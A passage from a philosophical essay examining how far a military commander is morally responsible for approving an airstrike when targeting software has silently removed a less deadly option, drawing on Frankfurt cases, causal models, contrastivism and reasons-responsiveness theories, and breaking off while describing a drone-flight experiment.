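The reverse can also happen. Suppose D is missing because of faulty data, and the commander studies the screen and picks A over the less deadly C. The software has failed to track a relevant fact, so the system may not have been under meaningful human control, but the commander is still to blame for preferring A to C. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their conditions as design requirements for systems, and these can help an inquiry find out who should answer for D's absence. To judge the commander, the inquiry would also have to ask which reasons the commander recognised and would have acted on.

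### Control over a risk

In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defended commanders' responsibility with an account of control. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they didn't. This does not require the machine to respond to moral reasons.

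He applies this to an autonomous weapon that a commander has ordered to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In similar situations it might have bombed something else, or nothing, so the commander did not control that particular bombing. But the commander did control the risk of a bombing, because without the order there would have been no such risk.

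Himmelreich describes a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies, but this doesn't excuse him. In another example, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to an injured climber who will otherwise die, and both the climber and a ranger are killed. People may fairly ask the leader to justify taking the risk, even if the leader is not to blame. Himmelreich claims only that control is no obstacle to holding commanders responsible in this way. Whether they are also blameworthy depends on other things, such as the evidence they had and the duties of their role.

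On this account our commander controls strike A, which will happen if and only if the commander approves it, but not D, which no order would produce. A commander who was free not to use the software, however, controlled the risk that its list would omit a better strike, and may have to answer for taking it. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who had a real choice about using the weapon, so it would not cover a commander whose superiors imposed the software.

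The hidden backup case is harder. A will happen whatever the commander orders, so the case does not meet Himmelreich's definition of control. This does not excuse the commander, because Himmelreich offers the definition only as a sufficient condition for control.

### Control without time

The power to approve or refuse is worth little without time to use it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, therefore extend the demand for meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. Sometimes the situation itself leaves little time. A nuclear missile, for example, typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that software that detects launches faster would give leaders more time to think, because leaders would have to check whether the warning was correct,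 which could use up all the time saved.

In other cases superiors create the shortage by expecting people to keep pace with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues illustrate this with press reports, based on anonymous sources, about Israeli targeting in Gaza. Our commander's deadline at dusk comes from the movement of the column, but the fear of punishment in the variant with the unusable button comes from superiors, who could remove that fear.

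Amoroso and colleagues argue that a human decision-maker must be able to act as a fail-safe and catch the software's errors. They propose that decision-makers must be able to assess whether the software's findings are true, judge its recommendations carefully, estimate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. To make this possible, they recommend interfaces that slow people down before the gravest decisions, a clear division of responsibilities, and training that teaches users to be sceptical.

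A commander could meet this whole requirement for A, B and C and still know nothing about D, because the requirement covers only what the software presents. Amoroso and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss the habit, described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, of treating the information in view as all there is. They use it to help explain why people accept the targets on a list. The same habit could explain why a commander shown three strikes does not wonder about a fourth. Training might prompt the commander to ask what is missing, but asking helps only if the software or a staff member can show the other thirty-seven strikes or explain the rule that removed them.

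## Whether a machine's filter works like Frankfurt's hidden intervener

The software had already removed thirty-seven strikes when the commander first looked at the screen, whereas Black, in Frankfurt's story about Jones, never does anything. Frankfurt's conclusion about Jones relied on Black's inactivity. People who accept that conclusion can therefore still disagree about whether the absence of D matters to the commander's responsibility, even if the commander approved A for reasons of their own.

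Frankfurt disregarded Black because removing him would change neither what happened nor why. Without the software, the commander would sometimes still have approved A, but at other times would have approved D.

### Two sets of equations

Causal models make the difference easier to see. Such a model lists the relevant events and gives each an equation stating what it depends on. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) applies one to a Frankfurt case in which Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not used poison, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith.

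The hidden backup has the same form. Let P stand for the commander's approval of A, F for the backup's firing and S for strike A:

- F = not P
- S = P or F

Beckers's example concerns responsibility for a consequence, Smith's death. It fits the commander's case because the backup would launch the strike without affecting the commander's decision.

The commander approved, so P is true, F is false and S is true. The approval caused the strike on a definition that the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl developed, which lets us hold other events as they really were while we vary the one we are testing. The backup did not fire, so we keep F false, and when we make P false there is no strike. If we did not hold F fixed, making P false would make F true and the strike would still happen, which might suggest that the approval made no difference and so caused nothing. Beckers prefers a different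 definition of causation, which gives the same result, and calls the structure early preemption, meaning that one cause prevents another that would have had the same effect.

The filter needs different equations. Let R stand for the software's data and ranking rule, L for the list on the screen and K for the commander's choice:

- L = f(R)
- K = g(L)

Here f is how the software turns its data into a list, and g is how the commander picks from that list. In the backup's equations, the commander's approval determines what the backup does, and the backup does not affect the approval. In the filter's equations, the software determines the list, and the list affects the choice. We therefore cannot extend Frankfurt's verdict to the filter on the ground that the machine did nothing.

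Whether leaving out D mattered depends on g. Whether the filter is idle or active, g yields A from the short list. From all forty strikes, g yields A if the filter is idle and D if it is active.

Some versions of Frankfurt's argument replace the waiting intervener with an obstacle already in place, like Hunt's walls in the brain. *Blockage Cases* describes such obstacles as mechanisms that prevent alternatives from arising without causing them not to arise. But the software causes D's absence. It assessed D along with the others, and D would have reached the screen if nothing had cut the list to three.

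### The "only because" test

Frankfurt's replacement for PAP excuses people who did what they did only because they could not have done otherwise. A commander who knows nothing of the hidden backup cannot have approved A because of it, so the principle does not excuse the approval.

The deaths are harder to judge, since the commander could not have prevented them. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the commander is not responsible for them, because no available choice would have guaranteed a different outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case by William Rowe that supports the opposite conclusion. You throw a switch that sends a train onto a track where someone has tied up a dog, and the dog dies. Unknown to you, Peter would have thrown the switch if you hadn't. Rowe holds you responsible for the dog's death, although you could not have prevented it.

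Other definitions make the answer depend on what the commander believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blameworthiness by how much a person's act raised the probability of the outcome, as that person saw it. A commander who thinks refusing will prevent the strike is therefore blameworthy for the deaths, but one who is certain the backup will fire has zero blameworthiness, even if that commander wants the civilians dead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and compare it to voting for a candidate whom the army would install anyway.

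Beckers objects with the example of a firing squad. If each member is certain that the others will kill the victim, nobody would be responsible. Beckers therefore adds that people who cannot make an outcome less likely are still responsible for it if they could have made it less likely that *they* caused it and didn't. Under this rule, a commander who knew about the backup and approved A anyway is responsible for the deaths. The rule seems better than the alternative, which would let an organisation free its officers from blame by installing a backup and telling them about it.

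An idle filter also gives the commander no excuse, because if we restore D, the commander still approves A for the same reasons. The requirement that the reasons stay the same is demanding. Suppose the commander approved A because it was the quickest strike on the screen, but the software had left out a quicker one. With all forty in view, that reason disappears. The commander might still approve A because the unit had practised it, but this would be a different reason, so the filter would count as active even though the same strike went ahead.

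Levy mentions a version of Hunt's argument that resembles the case of the idle filter. An intervener stands ready to act if a person even considers doing something else, and the person never does. The commander in the idle-filter case also never considers D, but because of the software. This difference does little to excuse the commander, since considering D would have changed nothing. The exclusion of D reflects only the designers' judgement, much as in Zeiser's case of Susan, but the approval of A still reflects the commander's.

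When the machine offers a single candidate, the commander sees only A and the button to approve nothing. A commander who approves A to stop the column does not approve it only because there was nothing else to do, so again the principle does not excuse the approval. We learn less about this commander from the record, however, because there was no B or C to pass over. Levy's argument that a complete block forces the choice does not apply while the refusal button works. If someone removed the button and the commander could not avoid approving, Levy would say that the screen had forced the approval. Frankfurt would still ask whether the commander approved only for that reason.

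### The active filter as an excuse

The active filter gives the commander a much better defence. He or she can truthfully say, "I ordered A only because D was not on the list." On the casualty figures used earlier, ten for A, six for C and four for D, showing D would have saved six people. Frankfurt thought that when we accept "I had to do it" as an excuse, we take the speaker to mean that it was not what they really wanted to do. This commander would have preferred D, and the software, unlike Black, intervened. Philosophers who blame Jones but think determinism excuses people could treat the software like determinism, at least as far as D is concerned.

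However, Frankfurt's principle covers people who could not have done otherwise, and the commander could have chosen B, C or nothing. Being unable to order D explains why the commander did not do so, but not why the commander ordered a strike that would kill ten people when refusal was possible.

That reply depends on the main idea of *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller 2018), that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

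Miller reports the philosopher David Lewis's proposal that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing something in the history of the first that would not have been in the history of the second. Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University had invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. D would have been missing from the screen whether the commander approved A or refused, so its absence cannot explain why the commander approved A rather than refusing, but the wish to stop the column can.

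The same is true of the commander's reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*, some philosophers hold that a fact is a reason for an act only in comparison with particular alternatives. If your guests are vegetarian, you have a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but not rather than mushroom risotto. Similarly, the approaching column is a reason to order A rather than nothing, but not rather than D, which would have stopped the column just as surely.

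The defence can answer that this reply assumes the commander would weigh A against refusal the same way whatever else was on the screen. Ten deaths may look moderate beside a strike that would kill thirty, and excessive beside one that would kill four. Suppose seeing D would have convinced the commander that ten deaths were too many, and the commander would then have refused A even after learning that D could not be carried out. In that case, D's absence helps explain why the commander approved A instead of refusing it. This would reduce the commander's blame but probably not remove it, since a person does not need a smaller number for comparison to see that ten deaths are a great many.

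### Responsible for A rather than what?

If explanations and reasons depend on what we compare an act with, responsibility may too. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, defends a view of this kind about moral judgements in general, using an example from Alastair Norcross. Ten people are trapped in a burning building. Someone rescues nine of them at great risk, but not the tenth, whom she could also have rescued. It seems wrong to call her rescue of only nine either simply good or simply not good. Sinnott-Armstrong says that it was good in contrast with rescuing eight, but not in contrast with rescuing ten.

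We can describe the commander's responsibility in the same way. The commander is responsible for approving A rather than nothing, and whether that deserves blame depends on what the column would have done. The commander is also responsible for approving A rather than C, and is to blame for the four extra deaths if there was no good reason to prefer A. But the commander is not responsible for approving A rather than D. In the video lecture *Contrastivism #2 (Free Will)*, Sinnott-Armstrong applies the same idea to freedom, saying that people are free only relative to relevant alternatives. The commander was free to choose between A and refusal but not between A and D.

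This holds for the idle filter too, although that commander would have rejected D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who sees a man being beaten outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Unknown to him, every phone in the city is out of order. Bob seems not to be responsible for failing to call the police, though he may be responsible for not trying. Likewise, the commander with the idle filter could not have ordered D, so not ordering it was not a failure to do something possible. If that commander cares too little about civilians, our evidence is the choice of A over C.

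Not everyone accepts the principle behind this judgement of Bob. The encyclopedia also describes Luke, a lazy lifeguard who doesn't bother to save a swimmer. If he had considered a rescue, an overwhelming fear would have paralysed him. Luke does seem responsible, even though he could not have saved the swimmer. But Luke's fear never arose, whereas the phones were already dead and the software had already removed D.

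Dennis Temple, whom Miller also discusses, denied that contrastive questions are special, because he thought "Why A rather than D?" just means "Why A and not D?" Someone who agreed could drop the contrasts and reach the same result with two ordinary judgements, that the commander is responsible for approving A and is not responsible for failing to order D. The contrasts are useful mainly because they keep us from treating the excuse for not ordering D as an excuse for approving A.

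Formal measures of responsibility already include a comparison of this kind. Beckers measures how strongly an act contributed to an outcome by subtracting the outcome's probability given another act from its probability given that act. Suppose the commander thought there was a 90 per cent chance that A would kill at least seven people, and a 20 per cent chance that C would. Choosing A raised the probability by 70 percentage points compared with C and, if we count only deaths from the strike, by 90 compared with refusing. The measure does not compare A with D, because it covers only acts that the commander could perform.

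People rarely state a contrast when they assign responsibility. Norcross thinks the context supplies one, so "the rescue was good" can be true in one conversation and false in another. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that Norcross has not told us how to identify the appropriate alternative in each context, and prefers to state the contrast openly without claiming that any alternative is the appropriate one. This works well for explaining the strike to different people. The relatives of the dead may ask why the commander used A rather than D, a superior may ask why the commander struck at all, and both can get a true answer. A tribunal deciding on a penalty has to be more selective, because it would be unfair to penalise the commander for choosing a strike worse than one the commander could not order.

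### Telling an idle filter from an active one

A filter leaves the same record whether it was idle or active, and the commander may not know which it was. Frankfurt acknowledged a similar difficulty with the third Jones, who had made his decision before he was threatened.

Beckers defines an intervention in a causal model as setting a variable to a chosen value while leaving every other equation unchanged. For this test, we would set L to all forty strikes, keep g unchanged, and check whether K is still A and whether the reasons are the same.

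Nobody can do this exactly with a person. By the time an inquiry asks, the commander knows about D, knows who died, and has an interest in the answer. An inquiry could instead give the commander similar decisions with complete lists, without revealing which strikes the software would have removed. This would show how the commander tends to choose, but could not prove what he or she would have chosen that afternoon. Testing other officers would be less useful, since they might choose differently. Both tests work only if the software kept a record of the options it discarded. If it saved only A, B and C, an inquiry may never learn that D existed.

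The test is also ambiguous about time. Forty strikes take longer to study than three, and the commander had only until dusk. With the full list, the commander might have found and approved D given unlimited time, but might have approved the first acceptable strike given the same few minutes. If only the cut to three made careful study possible, it seems unfair to compare the actual choice with one that nobody had time to make. An inquiry should therefore compare the short list with other lists the commander could have used before dusk, such as one showing the three least deadly strikes.

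The result may also vary from one trial to the next. If a commander approves D in six trials out of ten and A in the other four, it is unclear whether the filter counts as active or idle. Frankfurt's "only because" assumes a definite answer about what would have happened without the obstacle, and there may not be one.

The commander's choice from the original screen provides some evidence even without a test. A commander who passed over C, which would have killed fewer people than A, might well have passed over D for the same reason. But C might have had a drawback that D lacked, such as an untried weapon, so the inference is weak unless we know why the commander rejected C.

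Much of the judgement about the commander doesn't depend on whether the filter was active or idle. In both cases the commander approved A when he or she could have refused, and could not have ordered D. The difference matters more for judging the people who designed the software. If the filter was active, limiting the list to three strikes led to six more deaths. If it was idle, showing D would have saved nobody, so the designers' rule, however careless, made no difference to who died.

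## Which reasons a commander must be able to act on when the list is fixed

Whether the filter was idle or active, the commander approved A for reasons. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, that gives the commander enough control if the process behind the approval is moderately responsive to reasons to do otherwise. In their examples, there is usually only one way to do otherwise, such as Ann keeping her money or Jones voting for someone else. The commander could order C, order nothing, ask for a longer list or set the software aside, and a reason to do one of these may not be a reason to do the others.

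A commander might always pick the least deadly of three options but never refuse all three, however many people the strikes would kill. This commander easily meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard when approving A, because some reasons would have led the commander to choose C instead. The standard requires only that some reason would have led the person to act differently, and it doesn't distinguish between choosing another strike and refusing to strike.

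### Four kinds of reason

If a commander's responsibility for approving A can differ from their responsibility for striking at all, it makes sense to test their sensitivity to reasons separately for each. Four kinds of reason are relevant, and each could support a different judgement.

1. Reasons to prefer one listed strike to another, such as C's lower death toll. A commander who can act on these can be responsible for choosing A over B or C.
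2. Reasons against every listed strike, such as news that the column has turned back. A commander who can act on these can be responsible for striking at all.
3. Reasons to look beyond the list. Perhaps all three strikes use aircraft, although an artillery battery is within range. A commander who can act on these can be responsible for leaving D undone, provided that looking would have uncovered it.
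4. Reasons to distrust the list, such as a mistake last week that put a school on the wrong side of a river. A commander who can act on these can be responsible for relying on the software.

One fact can give a commander reasons of several kinds. Suppose a drone video shows families on the road who aren't included in the casualty estimate for option A. That is a reason against A and also a reason to distrust the estimates for B and C. A commander who just switches to C has responded only to the first reason.

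The separation would be unnecessary if, as Fischer and Ravizza claim, anyone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. That claim is least plausible when acting on some reasons has worse consequences for the agent than acting on others. A commander can switch from A to C without penalty, but refusing all three may end a career. Someone may find it easy to act on one kind of reason and very hard to act on another, even though their powers of judgement are the same in both cases.

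### Ten situations and a display that leaves things out

A hypothetical count of ten situations shows how much depends on what we include in the mechanism. Each situation differs from the actual one by a single fact that gives the commander decisive reason not to strike A. In one, a school bus has broken down beside the road. In another, the enemy soldiers have surrendered. With full information, the commander would recognise the reason in eight situations and act on it in six. In the other two of those eight, the commander would strike anyway for fear of looking hesitant.

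However, the display leaves out the relevant fact in five of the eight, so the commander would recognise only three of the ten reasons. How many of these would lead to a refusal depends on which facts are missing. If the display still shows the two reasons that the commander would ignore, only one remains to act on. If it leaves out both, the commander would act on all three. If the omissions fall at random among the eight, the commander would act on an average of 2.25.

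| | Display as the commander's circumstances | Display as part of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons recognised | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Reasons acted on | 6 of 10 | 1 to 3 of 10 |
| Strong responsiveness | Fails | Fails |
| Weak responsiveness | Passes | Passes |
| Moderate responsiveness | Probably passes | Depends on which three |

Strong responsiveness would require ten out of ten, and weak responsiveness only one. Moderate responsiveness falls between them, but Fischer and Ravizza set no numerical threshold for it. They ask whether the reasons the person would recognise form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones. Eight out of ten is probably enough, unless the two the commander misses are very odd.

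With three out of ten, the result depends on which three they are. If the display shows only fog over the road, a shortage of bombs and a change in the column's route, the commander would recognise no moral reason against A and would fail. But if it shows the school bus, a crowded market and an ambulance, and the five missing facts all concern people inside buildings, the commander might pass, because the pattern is easy to understand: the drone's camera cannot see through roofs. If random faults had hidden the same number of facts, the pattern would be harder to explain and the commander more likely to fail. It seems wrong that a systematic blind spot should make the commander more responsible than a random one would. This is a weakness in relying on patterns, much like the one that Todd and Tognazzini found with Tony.

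### Does the display belong to the mechanism?

Fischer and Ravizza leave Black's chip out of Jones's mechanism because the chip did nothing. The display was working when the commander approved A, so they cannot leave it out for the same reason. Fischer argues that we should look for anything in the actual sequence that undermines responsibility, and the display is part of that sequence.

The display is one of the commander's sources of information, along with the map, the radio and eyesight. A judge might convict a defendant because her clerk has mislaid a letter that would have cleared him. She didn't know about the letter, but we wouldn't conclude that her reasoning was unresponsive. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) allow for this in *The Inevitable* by treating ignorance as a separate condition. If the display is like the clerk, the facts missing from it may give the commander an excuse of ignorance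 in situations where they matter, but they don't reduce the commander's control.

Fischer and Ravizza suggest that their lack of an explicit criterion for telling mechanisms apart may do no harm. If we are unsure about someone's responsibility in exactly the cases where we are unsure about the mechanism, the theory will be as vague as its subject. But it is unclear whether the display belongs to the commander's mechanism, and quite clear that a commander who knew that A would kill ten people and C six can be to blame for choosing A.

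Their ownership condition supports the same conclusion. If the display were part of the mechanism, the commander would have to take responsibility for it before being responsible for anything done with its help. An officer posted to the unit yesterday would not have done so, and would escape blame even for choosing A over C with the casualty figures in plain view. When judging the commander, then, it is better to treat the display as part of the circumstances. Whatever it would have left out in other situations, it showed A's ten civilian deaths that afternoon.

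The lower figures are still useful. If we judge the whole system, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose, the relevant count is three out of ten, which is poor.

A commander can also get into the habit of considering only what the display shows. Suppose a scout radios that a bus has broken down beside the road. One commander would cancel the strike, while another would ignore the scout because the screen shows an empty road. The second commander's way of deciding now misses whatever the screen misses. Taken alone, this would help the defence, since a mechanism that doesn't respond to reasons excuses the person who acts on it. But a commander who had good reasons to distrust the display can be to blame for letting the habit form.

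### When every listed strike would kill civilians

Suppose the display works perfectly and every strike it lists would kill civilians. Fischer and Ravizza describe a similar case. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan, who had nothing to do with the launch, can deflect the missile with a weapon, but she is too close to Washington to keep it from hitting the city. She sends it towards a less populous district. They hold that Joan may be responsible for the missile's hitting one district instead of another, but not for its hitting Washington.

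This case counts against Robert Heinaman's proposal that people are responsible for a state of affairs if they knowingly and intentionally do something that helps to explain it. Joan's shot helps to explain why a missile landed where it did in Washington, so Heinaman would have to hold her responsible for the bombing of the city. The case also shows that it is a mistake to infer, from Joan's responsibility for the missile's hitting a certain district, that she is responsible for its hitting that district or some other one. An inquiry would make the same mistake if it inferred from a commander's choice to bomb a farm that the commander is responsible for a bomb's falling somewhere in the valley, when a bomb would have fallen there anyway.

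Joan's case seems to support Peter van Inwagen's view that people are responsible for a consequence only if they could at some time have prevented it. Fischer and Ravizza answer with Sam, who shoots a mayor for his own reasons. His friend Jack has put a device in Sam's brain that would have made him shoot if he had wavered. Sam could not have prevented the mayor's death, just as Joan could not have saved Washington, yet he seems responsible for it.

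They explain the difference by requiring both that the mechanism behind the person's act respond to reasons and that the process leading from the act to the consequence be sensitive to what the person does. To test that sensitivity, they imagine the person acting differently while the same kind of process runs, and they ignore any event that did not actually happen but would have started a new chain leading to the same result. Jack's device never switched on, so they leave it out, and without it the mayor would have lived if Sam had not pulled the trigger. Elizabeth's missile was already in the air, so they keep it in, and it would have hit Washington whatever Joan did.

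The hidden backup in the commander's case resembles Jack's device. On this test the commander is responsible for the deaths from A, even though the backup would have caused them anyway, but under van Inwagen's principle the commander is not. The enemy column resembles the missile, because it was already on its way when the commander saw the list. If the harm is defined as "civilians die or the column gets through", the commander is not responsible for it on either view, or on Naumov and Tao's definition.

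A commander who can refuse all three strikes, with no backup that would launch one anyway, is not in Joan's position. The case would match hers if the software had begun a countdown that nobody could stop and would launch A at dusk unless the commander substituted B or C. The commander would then not be responsible for the fact that civilians died, but could be responsible for the fact that ten died instead of six. To be responsible for that difference, the commander need only be able to respond to reasons for choosing one listed strike over another, and a commander with that ability could not object that every option was terrible.

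Fischer and Ravizza, like Frankfurt, excuse people who bring about a consequence only because they believe they cannot prevent it. But it's hard to see why a commander who knew about the backup would approve a strike only because it would happen anyway.

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends a condition that requires only that the person has at some time been able to act otherwise than they did. Almost every commander meets this condition, so it would rarely excuse one. It also does not help decide what the commander is responsible for.

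### Responsibility for not ordering D

Nobody ordered D, which would have killed fewer people than any option on the screen. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses "omission" so broadly that people omit whatever they don't do, including stopping the Earth's rotation. In that sense the commander omitted D, but it does not follow that the commander is responsible for omitting it.

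Fischer again excuses John for failing to save the child beyond the sharks, but not for failing to try. He takes the same view of Sue, who hates the local farmers and withholds a rain dance that she wrongly believes would end their drought. Despite her malice, he excuses her for failing to end the drought because she couldn't have done so.

Inability does not seem to excuse Luke, the lifeguard whom fear would have paralysed, and Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger suggests why. The ranger could apparently stop a forest fire by starting a smaller one in its path, but decides not to. In one version, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet, so the ranger is not responsible for failing to stop the fire, because trying would have been useless. In another, the fuel and matches are fine, but a neurologist stands ready to prevent the ranger from deciding to act. McIntyre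 thinks this ranger is responsible, because a ranger who had decided to act and tried would have succeeded. Randolph Clarke reaches a similar conclusion about a man who forgets to babysit while a scientist stands ready to keep him from remembering. Fischer explains both groups of cases by extending guidance control to omissions.

D resembles the leaking tank, and the commander has an even better excuse than John. John thought he could save the child and chose not to, which shows how little he cared. The commander never rejected D, so its absence from the orders is no evidence of how the commander weighs civilian lives.

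The commander could have tried to find something less deadly than A. Suppose there had been time, and the software could have shown the other thirty-seven strikes on request. A commander who noticed that a nearby battery was missing from the list, and didn't ask about it, might be responsible for leaving D undone, because asking would have led to D. If asking would have been useless, the commander would be responsible only for not asking, like Moya's doctor, who never opened her case.

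The obstacle might also appear only when someone tries to choose D. Suppose D is on the screen, and the commander sees that it would kill four people but chooses A instead. The commander doesn't know that the software would have locked D if anyone had tried to select it. Fischer and Ravizza would hold this commander responsible for leaving D undone, just as they blame John in the case of the penned sharks. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* challenges their distinction between that case and the one where the sharks are already in the water. It argues that if John is not responsible when the sharks are in the water, he is not responsible when they are in the pen, and if he is not responsible then, he is not responsible when an irresistible urge would have kept him on the beach. Anyone who accepts these steps must excuse John for failing to save the child even in a case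 built like Frankfurt's own. This dispute matters less for the commander, because passing over D while believing it was available already shows how the commander weighed six extra deaths.

A different problem arises when two people fail and neither could have succeeded alone. In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio (2004) imagines a chemical leak that will cause an explosion unless you and a colleague, in separate rooms, press your buttons at the same moment. You cannot contact each other, you both go on reading magazines, and the plant explodes. In another version, a machine is supposed to press the other button, but the button sticks. In both versions, pressing your button would not have prevented the explosion. Sartorio holds you responsible for it when your colleague failed, but not when the button stuck. If your colleague's failure excused you, yours would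 excuse your colleague, and nobody would be responsible for a disaster that happened only because two people behaved badly.

On her view, the failure to press both buttons together caused the explosion, and you are responsible for the explosion because you share responsibility for that joint failure. She does not claim that your own failure caused it. If your failure were a cause even when the other button was stuck, she argues, any omission could count as a cause of whatever came later. Someone's failure to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin would be a cause of a plant's death in Argentina, because there might have been a man who would have flown there and watered it if that person had carried the umbrella.

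Suppose D could have reached the commander only if the designers had made the software keep its discarded strikes and the commander had asked to see them. Neither happened. The commander can say that asking would have been useless, and the designers can say that nobody would have looked. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, neither is responsible. Sartorio's argument suggests that they share responsibility for the six deaths that D would have avoided, at least if each had a duty to do their part. If the designers had made the software keep the strikes but a disk fault had erased them, the commander would be responsible only for not asking.

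This makes the commander's responsibility depend on something the commander couldn't know. Sartorio accepts this kind of luck, though she leaves open why a mechanical failure excuses someone when a human failure does not. In software, the line between the two is often unclear. Perhaps nobody chose a ranking rule that a system learned from data, but somebody may have neglected to test it. Her argument also doesn't apply to a commander who merely would have ignored D if it had appeared. In the button case, you had a button and didn't press it, whereas the commander with the idle filter never had the chance.

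### Recommendations whose grounds the commander cannot follow

The commander may understand what a strike will do without understanding why the software recommends it. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, begins with the second game that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move shocked expert commentators, and AlphaGo itself estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Later commentary treated it as the move that won the game. Simpson calls this combination "unpredictable brilliance". He attributes it partly to the huge number of games AlphaGo had played against itself, and partly to its goal, which led it to choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one.

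Simpson expects software that advises commanders to behave similarly. It might propose sending a tank into a town where officers would normally send infantry, because it calculates that enemy infantry are unlikely to be there and that speed will decide the fight. The commander sees an obvious danger but may not see the calculation. She cannot judge the proposal by accepted military principles, because it contradicts them. Simpson concludes that she can only consider how reliable the software is in general, which is mainly for those who developed and approved it to establish. In his view, if she uses it as instructed, she is not to blame for a bad result. Responsibility shifts to the institutions that authorise and regulate the system, and sometimes nobody is blameworthy, because the expected benefits justified the risk to innocent people. He extends this to unsurprising recommendations, and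 adds that the commander loses her claim to praise.

On this view, the commander's remaining task is to notice reasons to distrust the system, chiefly signs that it does not suit the situation. Simpson even thinks that commanders have a duty to follow recommendations when their military knows that the software does better at achieving the military's objectives and limiting the risk to soldiers and civilians. But he also points out that training cannot reproduce a real enemy, who adapts. Reliability measured beforehand may therefore be a poor guide when a strange recommendation appears, which makes his condition for the duty hard to meet.

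His argument is strongest when the commander cannot tell whether a plan will work, and weaker when the choice is between known harms. A commander who cannot understand why the algorithm ranked A first still knows that A will kill ten people and C will kill six, and can see that difference as a reason to prefer C.

In a 2022 passage quoted by Kozlovski, Baum and colleagues argue that people are responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know it "under relevant descriptions". Herbert knew that he was rejecting April, but not that he was discriminating against her. The commander knows that approving A means ordering a strike that will kill ten people, and choosing it over one that would kill six, but is not in a position to know that it means killing six more people than necessary. Opacity therefore excuses the commander only under that last description.

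They recommend that decision-support systems give reasons for their recommendations, as human experts do. Santoni de Sio replies that explainability is useful but neither necessary nor sufficient to close gaps in responsibility. Both points seem right for the commander. Learning that the software ranks by speed would give the commander good reason to distrust the list when civilian lives were at stake. But an explanation that covered only A, B and C could be complete and accurate without revealing that D existed. To help with D, it would have to include why the software dropped the other strikes.

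Simpson would resist giving up much for such explanations. In his view, a patient may refuse an AI's recommended treatment because nobody can explain it, since the risk is the patient's own. Commanders impose risks on others, so he thinks they may not accept worse results to get an explanation. That seems right if the explanation would only satisfy curiosity. But an explanation showing that a ranking ignored civilian deaths is evidence about results, and a commander who asks for it is trying to reduce harm.

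### Would any commander pass?

If commanders were responsible for a strike only when they were sensitive to all four kinds of reason, nearly every commander who has worked with a human staff might be excused. Commanders have long chosen between plans that other people drew up, using reports they couldn't check, with little time to ask what the staff had rejected. A tired intelligence officer could leave out the same five facts as the display. Few people would conclude that such commanders were never responsible for their orders, so the same omissions by software can't be enough to excuse a commander.

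This is a good objection to a blanket requirement, but it has much less force if each judgement requires only the kind of sensitivity that supports it. A commander whose staff never mentioned a better plan is usually not to blame for failing to carry it out, but may still be to blame for choosing a worse plan over a better one they did offer. People already judge human staffs and their commanders in roughly this way, and the same standard applies to software and the officers who use it.

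The separation could let an organisation shield itself too easily by leaving its officers very little to decide. Simpson describes an imaginary weapon that must engage 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds, and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She formally approves every shot but has no time to weigh reasons. Simpson doubts that she would be responsible for mistakes, and says that a military that blamed her to protect itself would be exploiting her. She may be responsible for agreeing to the job, if she understood it. Responsibility for the shots would have to lie mainly with those who designed and approved the arrangement, and identifying them would require records of who decided what.

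It is also unclear how much sensitivity of each kind is enough. A commander who would refuse every strike on the list only if each threatened to kill thousands is like Mele's agoraphobic, and meets Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard for acting on reasons. If the chosen strike killed ten people, an inquiry would need to know how hard it was for this commander to refuse, not just whether a higher death toll would have led to a refusal.

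## What experiments show about restricted options and responsibility

Experiments can measure whether people feel responsible after a machine has narrowed their options, or whether they blame someone else in that position. These reactions cannot establish who is responsible, because people may feel guilty about a death they could not have prevented and feel nothing about one they caused carelessly. They still matter to the dispute, because one reason for putting a person in charge of a machine is to have somebody who takes responsibility for what happens, and because Frankfurt's argument persuades only readers who agree that Jones is to blame.

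### Ten drone flights

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how people judge their own responsibility when software has removed some of their options. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying by itself. Towards the end of each flight, a sound signalled a problem, such as a failing battery or a nearby obstacle. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing at once. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

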